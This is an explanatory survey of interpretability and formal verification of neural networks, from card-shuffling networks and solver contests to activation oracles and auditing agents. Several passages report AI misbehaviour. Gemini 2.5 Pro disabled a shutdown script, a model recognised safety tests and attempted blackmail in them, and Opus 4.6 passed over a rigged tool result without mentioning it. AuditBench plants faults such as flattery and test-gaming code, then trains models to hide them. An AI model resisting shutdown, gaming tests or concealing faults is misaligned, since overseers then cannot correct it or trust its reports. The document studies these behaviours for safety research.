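A dispute over some much smaller networks shows that an explanation can look convincing and still be incomplete. These networks learn to combine the elements of a group, which in mathematics is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a group. Doing two of these shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives the two shuffles and has to output the single one.

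In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set out to reconcile two accounts of how such networks do this. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer.

In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the network works by elimination. In their account, each neuron is associated with a large set of shuffles, such as the 24 that move the first card to third place. When the correct answer lies outside that set, the neuron raises the scores of all the shuffles outside it. With enough neurons, only one shuffle has the highest score.

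Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrix account didn't explain how the ReLU units could multiply matrices. The elimination account left many weights undetermined, and a network could fit the account and still perform badly.

In the simplest version of their own account, the network has learned five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each shuffle has a matrix that rearranges these points as the shuffle rearranges the cards. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of points. The first team noticed these matrices. The second team's sets arise because many different shuffles move a given point to the same place.

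For input shuffles x and y, the circuit gives each candidate answer z the score

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′))

The sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′. Here ρ(g) is the matrix for a shuffle g, a is a fixed vector, and the small T means that we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. x⁻¹zy⁻¹ equals the shuffle that does nothing exactly when z is the right answer, and its matrix then leaves every point in place. Each point's product with itself is larger than its product with any other point. The ReLU factor is zero when b = b′, so these large products don't count against the right answer, but they can count against a wrong answer because it moves some of the points.

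Human insight helped find this structure. The researchers guessed one of the relations between the weights by analogy with an earlier study of modular arithmetic, and one researcher predicted that the vectors in the weights would form a set that the shuffles rearrange. Once they knew the steps, though, a program could extract the points and vectors from each network automatically, so a person had to supply the idea only once for this family of networks.

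### A guarantee for about half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task, each from random starting weights. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network, in what is called a compact proof.

Their verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Since its scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, one run gives the right answer's lead on all 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct only if the lead is larger than that limit, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee too low but never too high.

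The networks' true average accuracy was 100%. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but could guarantee nothing for about half, so its average guarantee was 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Its running time grows with the square of the number of shuffles, while the time for trying every input grows with the cube, so its advantage should increase for larger groups. These figures don't include the time researchers spent finding the explanation.

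On inspection, 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the features that the two earlier teams described, and Wu and colleagues didn't realise that they didn't fully understand some of the networks until the proofs failed.

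They also tried to derive guarantees from the elimination account, but every guarantee came out at 0%. They don't treat this as a refutation, since turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement and they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions.

Wu and colleagues are more critical of the interventions that Stander's team offered as support. They repeated them on networks trained to do addition modulo 53, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of numbers modulo 53 has no smaller groups inside it from which to form the necessary sets, so the elimination account can't apply. The results still followed the same pattern. Reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing the signs of both inputs' weights left it at 99.69%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved performance.

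An intervention can therefore refute an explanation, but passing the test may be only weak evidence for it if rival explanations predict the same result. This weakens the argument that people can check hand-made explanations by intervening, although some interventions are much stricter tests than others. The Sokoban researchers made the agent push a box along a particular detour, which few rival explanations would predict.

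### Whether an explanation carries over to another network

An explanation of one network is more useful if it also applies to others. The explanation of the Sokoban agent largely does, as long as the design stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points (seeds) and wrote a simple program to label channels by how well they predict future moves. The program found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. The weights that extend plans looked similar, and those that choose between routes looked broadly similar. The program's box and agent labels scored 73.7% against the researchers' own on a measure that counts both missed and false labels, so it cannot fully replace inspection.

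There is less evidence about other designs and tasks. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that networks with other designs may learn a different algorithm. The card-shuffling networks are more worrying because all 100 had the same design and task, yet an explanation that gave excellent guarantees for some gave none for others.

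Researchers have investigated this question most thoroughly for modular addition. In 2023 two teams described different algorithms for it. Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" algorithm then adds the two angles, while the "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. Training settings can affect which algorithm a network learns, and a single network can learn both.

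*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are two versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

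The networks appear to do something similar with approximate sets. A neuron's input follows a wave of some frequency around the circle, so it fires for numbers that are close together when counted around the circle in steps of a certain size. Several frequencies together identify the answer, even when the modulus is prime and the exact theorem can't break the problem into smaller ones.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula, which assumes randomly chosen frequencies, implies that five frequencies are enough for numbers modulo 59 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For numbers modulo 590, seven frequencies are enough to give the same chance.

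They tested the idea on MLPs and transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed a second kind of wave. This is good evidence that the solutions have something in common.

But the researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem where it applied, and broadened the idea when many frequencies didn't fit. A broader template covers more networks but predicts less about each one. The researchers also can't explain why some one-layer networks learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while networks with an extra layer or a learned representation of the inputs learn only a handful.

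Their proposal that the same kind of algorithm appears for every group is still a conjecture. For shuffles, they rely on the elimination account, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from it.

The shared algorithm also leaves out differences that matter for verification. In the pizza version, if two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum. The clock version doesn't have this problem, but pizza networks need additional frequencies to handle these pairs. To find out which sums a particular network is most likely to get wrong, someone would still have to find out which version it had learned.

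## Verification by exhaustive checking and proof

If a program can prove that an agent behaves as required on every input, nobody needs an explanation of the agent, whether general or hand-made. Many researchers in formal verification think that safety-critical uses require such a proof. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest between programs that attempt these proofs, and they consider guarantees essential for certifying robots and other autonomous systems. Collins Aerospace, which set some of the contest's problems, wants to be able to show aviation authorities that a trained network has no unintended functions.

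For CoinRun, such a proof would have to cover every possible level, wherever the coin was. This is hard because the number of possible inputs grows very quickly.

### Counting inputs

The eight-input circuit has 2^8 = 256 cases. A small network that reads four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64^4, or about 16.8 million, which is still manageable. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of exactly ten tokens. A machine that tried a billion every second would need about 3 × 10^30 years, and most real prompts are much longer.

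Trying inputs one by one is therefore hopeless for language models, so solvers deal with whole sets of inputs at once.

### How solvers avoid listing inputs

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, which can each be any real number from 0 to 4. It has two ReLU units:

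h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The network chooses class 1 if h1 ≥ 4 × h2, and class 2 otherwise. Suppose we want to prove that it chooses class 1 whenever x1 + x3 is at least 4. A solver can do this in three steps:

1. **Bound each unit.** The total inside the first unit is always between 0 and 12, so the unit never cuts anything off and behaves like a plain sum. The total inside the second is between −8 and 4, so that unit could be on or off. These bounds alone would allow h1 = 0 and h2 = 4, which would give class 2, so they don't settle the question.
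2. **Split the undecided unit into two cases.** If the second unit is off, h2 is 0. Since h1 is never negative, h1 ≥ 4 × h2 and the network chooses class 1. If the second unit is on, x2 must be greater than x1 + x3.
3. **Discard impossible branches.** We assumed that x1 + x3 is at least 4, so the "on" case needs x2 to be greater than 4, which is outside its range. No input belongs to this branch.

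Checking two cases has settled the question for infinitely many inputs. Without the condition on x1 + x3, the "on" branch would include inputs such as (0, 4, 0), for which h1 is 0 and h2 is 4. The solver would then return this input as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

This method, called branch and bound, works better when the bounds are tight. Simple bounds are often loose because they don't account for different units depending on the same input. In the earlier network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each unit can reach 3 when x is between −3 and 3, so simple bounds allow a total of 6, even though the two units never reach 3 together.

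α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 contest, bounds units with straight lines instead of single numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 3)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never above (3 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 3, which is the true maximum, so the solver doesn't need to split anything. For networks with few inputs, some solvers also cut the input ranges into smaller boxes and bound each box separately.

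A solver's proof can also provide a kind of explanation. Kolárik and colleagues start from one input, such as (1, 1, 3), and look for a general condition that guarantees the same class. In this example, fixing x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 is enough, whatever x2 is, and so is letting x1 vary from 1 to 4 and x3 from 3 to 4. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is more general and covers both. Their tool can extract conditions of this form from the solver's proof that the class can't change. Such a condition shows which inputs are safe to vary, but not how the network computes its answer.

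### Why some networks are hard to check

Each split doubles the number of cases, so k undecided units can lead to 2^k branches, or about a million for 20 units and about 10^18 for 60. The number is often much smaller because the solver recalculates its bounds after every split, and settling one unit may settle others. In the absolute-value network, for instance, the second unit is off whenever the first is on.

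No known method avoids exponential growth on every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early solver called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A violation is easy to check once found, but a fast method that worked on every network would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode the whole list. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when that clause is false and 0 otherwise, so one unit can test one clause. Other units can detect any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. The network can then produce a certain output exactly when the clauses have a solution.

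The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that trained networks are usually hard or usually easy to verify. The 2026 contest included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four solvers got all of them right. This is consistent with the theorem, since a solver can be fast on those 100 problems and still take exponential time on others.

Proving that a network is safe may also be harder than proving that it is unsafe, because one input is enough to show a violation, whereas a proof that none exists may have to record every branch. No known method keeps all such proofs short.

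### What the latest solvers can prove

Each problem in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) combines a network, a property and a time limit, and a solver succeeds by proving the property or finding a counterexample. In the 2026 contest, 13 solvers attempted 3,618 problems, grouped into 30 sets, on 553 networks. Eight teams had competed on 25 sets a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 150.

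α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These are some of its results:

| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each property | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
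| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box in a space of 30 dimensions | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one image | 18 of 18 |

Solvers have become much faster at verifying the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 units, so there are up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three solvers settled all 186 within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

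The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a solver has proved about it. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but each proof about VGG16 covers only changes to a single image, ranging from one pixel to all of them. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, but the winning solver still left 77 problems unsolved when each pixel value could change by only 1/255 of its range.

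Another solver, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. This result calls for some caution because the researchers who set the problems had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a solver that wrongly declared everything safe would rarely have lost points. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

The safety certificates are closer to what verifying an agent requires, because they cover every state in a given range. A certificate is a network that marks some states as safe. The solver has to prove that every marked state meets the safety requirement, and that the controller never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, an agent that starts in a marked state stays safe. But the proof needs a mathematical model of how the world responds to each action. In another set of problems, about the stability of a small drone, that model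 was a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the guarantee applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

The contest's language problems avoid the 10^47 prompts. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units sorts the lists into two classes. The solvers verify the classifier on boxes around those lists and prove nothing about the language model.

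Splitting is essential to these results. SuperSimple, an entrant that searched for counterexamples and then used bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although SuperSimple also had no GPU to speed up its calculations. But splitting can be slow even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%, and on 14% for the worst network.

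Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so results very close to a boundary can change from one machine to another. Ladner and colleagues want solvers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the solver.

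### Proving something about a stand-in

If the agent's network is too hard to verify, one option is to verify a surrogate instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER for this purpose. The neural agent acts as the expert, and VIPER trains its decision tree in rounds:

1. The current tree plays the game, so that the data include situations its own mistakes lead to. In the first round, the expert plays.
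2. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state.
3. VIPER adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and resamples them, giving each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the reward the expert expects from s onwards, and min Q(s, a) is what it would expect after the worst possible action. States where a mistake is costly therefore appear more often.
4. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to the resampled examples.

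After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performed best. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to games with several agents.

The weighting helps keep the trees small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they are much smaller than trees from DAGGER, an older imitation method, but are not the best available compromise between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they can still grow too large for a person to follow. Even then, a program can trace the rule behind any action.

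A guarantee about the tree applies to the agent only where the two agree. Proving that they agree is another verification problem about the neural network, which the tree was meant to avoid. Some agents also cannot be approximated well by a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when a tree approximates the expert badly, the extracted policy also performs badly.

In practice, researchers often measure agreement on samples. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) studied a module that decides when an automated taxiing system should rely on its neural network and when it should switch to a safe controller. They searched for decision diagrams that best balance accuracy against simplicity. One diagram matched the module on 94% of the samples, a simpler one on 90%, and the simplest of the three on 61%.

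Agreement on 94% of moves is weak support for a guarantee. If the agent and the tree had a 94% chance of agreeing on each move, independently of the others, they would have only about a 0.2% chance of agreeing throughout a 100-move game. A single disagreement might also take the agent into states that the tree would never have reached. Deploying the tree itself avoids this problem but loses whatever skill the tree failed to copy.

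### Searching around a single decision

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the agent itself instead of a stand-in. It explains one action at a time, in games with a finite number of states. The user first describes each state with a few variables. In Taxi, played on a five-by-five grid, these are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, giving 500 states. Two states are neighbours if they differ by one step in one variable.

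The search begins at the state where the agent took the action and checks what the agent would do in each neighbouring state. If the action is the same, the search continues to that state's neighbours. Otherwise, it records the state and goes no further in that direction. This finds the complete connected region in which the agent acts the same way, along with the smallest changes that would make it act differently.

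For a trained agent about to pick up a passenger, the region contained only three states, which differed only in the destination. A small region is appropriate here because picking up is right only when the taxi and passenger are in the same place. For one driving decision, the region contained a single state halfway through training, when the agent was heading the wrong way, and 125 states at the end of training. A large region is a good sign for driving but would be a bad one for picking up, so a person has to understand the task to interpret the region's size.

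These explanations match the agent exactly, but with only 500 states, one could list everything the agent does. Searching a larger region takes more computation, and the amount grows very quickly when there are many variables. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has about 24,600 neighbours one step away and about 300 million two steps away. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops at the nearest changes, but this can also become enormous if those changes are several steps away.

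Even a complete region shows only where the agent would take the same action, not whether that action is safe there. Elashkin and Grumberg leave safety certificates to future work, along with using solvers to speed up the search.

### Making proofs shorter by understanding the network

Most solvers use a network's weights without any explanation of what the network is doing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such an explanation could make proofs shorter. ARC funded the work, and the proofs about card-shuffling networks later used the same approach.

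Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each transformer has one attention head, a component that gives each number a weight and passes on information from the numbers in proportion to their weights. They studied one transformer and found that its head multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, then copies what it attends to. If the four numbers include 40 and 43, 43 gets about 41 times as much weight as 40. Measurements on all 151 transformers supported the same account.

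Each proof combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights with a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, measuring a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations its program needs.

The brute-force proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million sequences of four numbers. It is exact, but the researchers could not feasibly run it on longer sequences. There are about 10^18 sequences of ten numbers.

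A second proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. If no smaller number causes an error when it fills all the free places, no mixture of those numbers does either. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the transformer makes its prediction) and one other. The computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

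To take less than cubic time, the shorter proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about the group. They also find the worst case for different parts of the transformer separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums of 0 and −10 gives −10, because y is taken to be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. The proofs reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

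| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Shorter than cubic | 70.2% | About 2 million |
| Shorter than cubic, without moving the average | 34.9% | About 2 million |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The next step reduces computation by only a further factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Proofs that used more understanding of the transformer tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter when the researchers' simplified account was closer to what the transformer did.

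But a gap of five percentage points is large if the concern is rare failures. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 sequences unaccounted for, although the average transformer gets only about 13,000 wrong. To rule out a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, a proof would need a gap of less than one in a billion.

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is small errors that build up. They replaced each of three matrices involved in attention with a simpler approximation, and each error was small. But they couldn't show that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. Their transformers had just one layer,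 so the problem could be much worse in deeper networks.

### Whether high stakes require proof

ARC takes this result as support for its view that proof is too strict for large networks. Assuming the worst about every incidental interaction can make a guarantee much weaker, even when the interactions are harmless. Suppose 10,000 unrelated errors each push a score up or down by 0.01. They mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 1, but a proof that can't show they are unrelated has to allow for a total of 100.

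A heuristic explanation can treat the errors as unrelated. Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, drafted one for the same transformer. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of using their worst-case values. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the transformer's true accuracy than the guarantees are.

This is encouraging, but the comparison is a little unfair to proof. A guarantee is supposed to be below the true value, and brute force could show how good the estimate was only because the transformer is small.

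People who think high stakes require proof can reply that an estimate is least trustworthy where a mistake matters most. In ARC's example of three rare conditions, one overlooked link could make the estimate far too low. A valid proof can't fail this way, because failing to understand a link only weakens the guarantee. That is a strong argument for preferring a proof when one is available, but it doesn't show that one can be found for a large network. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest that future work could move from worst-case proofs to heuristic guarantees.

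Developers can also train a network so that solvers can verify it, although this lowers its accuracy. Kaulen's best image classifier for small changes to the image was 83.5% accurate, and the solver could prove that its answer stayed correct under every permitted change for 66% of the images. For changes four times as large, the best figures were about 58% and 35%.

Another possibility is to verify a small component that guards a larger one. The module that Torfah and colleagues studied guards a neural network by deciding when to take control away from it. The researchers who set the contest's language problems similarly suggest using verified classifiers to screen what reaches a larger language model. The proof would cover the classifier's response to a list of 30 numbers but wouldn't show that those numbers capture what makes a request dangerous.

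## The case for partial explanations from general-purpose tools

Some researchers think developers can find a model's dangerous faults without proving anything about it or fully explaining it. They want tools that work on many models and give testable partial explanations. For example, if a language model cheats on coding tasks, an investigator has to find evidence of the cheating and confirm it by experiment, but she can do this without understanding most of the network.

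### Google DeepMind's pragmatic vision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In late 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped this goal because progress was disappointing and most techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

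The team now starts from a safety problem and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that should track progress on it. One such task is to train a hidden goal into a model and see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it. The team tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve looking inside the model.

In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a warning that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, and some models did so even when the instructions asked them to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

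Reading the chain of thought may not be enough if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The AI company Anthropic faced this problem with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests fell to 0% but which had also become much better at recognising those tests. Its researchers tried to suppress that recognition. They calculated a "steering vector" from the difference between the activations (the numbers inside the network) that two contrasting prompts produced, and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

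The researchers understood only roughly what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but they learned that the 0% rate was unreliable. It is less clear how far to trust the 8% rate, because subtracting a vector may have side effects. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under test, so the measured rate depends partly on which vector the testers choose.

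### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim of full understanding at about the same time in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared using partial tools to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives slow and sometimes misleading clues. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. He also argued that if nobody understands why a safety method works, it may stop working on future models without warning.

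Gao's team trains language models that are easier to interpret because their circuits are sparse. A 2022 study by other researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team has to build these models from scratch, and he accepts that the approach can't scale to the largest models. He hopes lessons from small models will help researchers interpret larger ones.

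One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, even with plenty of time to answer one question at a time. Being sure of an answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturned it. Heuristic arguments might relax this requirement, but the commenter had become less hopeful about them because some parts of real networks cancel the effects of others, and some make up for parts that researchers remove. ARC's hypothetical neuron that cancels a curve detector is therefore a practical concern.

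Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that partial tools may become less useful the more developers rely on them. If developers train a model until a tool stops detecting deception, they may only have taught the model to deceive in a way the tool can't detect. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could correct that instead. This is a good reason to keep pursuing fuller explanations and to be careful about training against a partial tool, but the faults that such tools find today are still real.

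### Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of activations. These are hard to interpret directly, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of patterns called features and rebuilds each list from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, each d is the fixed pattern for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. A person or another model works out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest.

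Circuit tracing then estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output, and researchers draw the results as an attribution graph. A simple estimate multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the output's score changes with that strength. If a feature has strength 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the output's score, the feature contributes about 1.5. This is approximate because the rate may change as the strength does.

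In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph while testing Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

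The model might have planned to mislead the user about the tool, or it might have relied on an answer it had already worked out. The graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The final answer drew on both the earlier calculation and the tool's result, but more strongly on the calculation. This supports the second explanation. A separate method found signs of deception only when the model gave its answer, which the researchers interpret as the model registering the mismatch.

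The procedure works on any prompt once someone has trained a dictionary for the model, but the finding is about one response and can't be used to predict which other tool results Opus 4.6 will ignore. A single successful graph is also weak evidence about how often circuit tracing gives a satisfying account, since researchers tend to publish the cases that make sense. Gao regards circuit tracing as a compromise that gives up some rigour so it can be used on the largest models.

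DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and now thinks it measured progress badly. It tracked how accurately a few features could rebuild a model's activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoder's dictionary of features to be useful. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Dictionaries were better for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

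### Models that read another model's activations

An alternative is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and train it to accept the target's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the copy's second layer, they change the activations at each placeholder as follows:

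h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the copy's list of activations at the placeholder, v is the list from the target, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers, in which it answers questions about the target's instructions, classifies texts, or predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracle can then read activations from versions of the target that have had further training, without being retrained for each one.

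Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could find a secret that wasn't in the text. They used 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT that had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Given activations from conversations that didn't reveal the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, in which the target followed hidden instructions in code, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

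Ordinary prompting is a stronger baseline. The best method that used only inputs and outputs had the target complete a user message beginning "The secret is…". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training method and built a broader set of tests. The average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is the score for guessing. They warn that oracles still often make things up. An oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and reasoning from that, in which case the investigator learns nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text.

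Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% accuracy on the secret-word test, compared with the earlier 21%. The difference may not mean that oracles had improved, because Karvonen and colleagues had already found that scores on this test depend on which activations the oracle receives. Bauer and colleagues' more useful result is a way to decide which answers to trust. They asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. They kept answers to 19.4% of the questions, and 94.3% of those answers were right. At those rates, 1,000 questions would produce about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and 806 questions would have no answer.

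Oracles need training questions with known answers, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do not. An NLA consists of two models. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

|h − R(V(h))|²

where V is the model that writes the text and R is the one that reconstructs the activations. The trained NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

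This formula doesn't require the text to be true or readable. The two models could develop a private code, but paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstruction, so this doesn't seem to have happened. The texts contain many false details. For example, given a passage about a Korean dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. Claims about a passage's general theme and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

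Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the texts describe something the target uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to say "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time. A success shows that the text captured something that influenced the rhyme, but it doesn't confirm every claim in the text.

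### Agents that investigate a model

Explanation tools need someone to decide where to look and how to interpret the results, and an AI agent can do this. The agent questions the target model, uses whatever tools it has, forms a hypothesis and tests it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models with planted faults, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

The 14 faults included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. For each fault, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the fault. They then trained every model not to confess. All the models were trained to imitate replies that revealed nothing, and some were also penalised for confessing.

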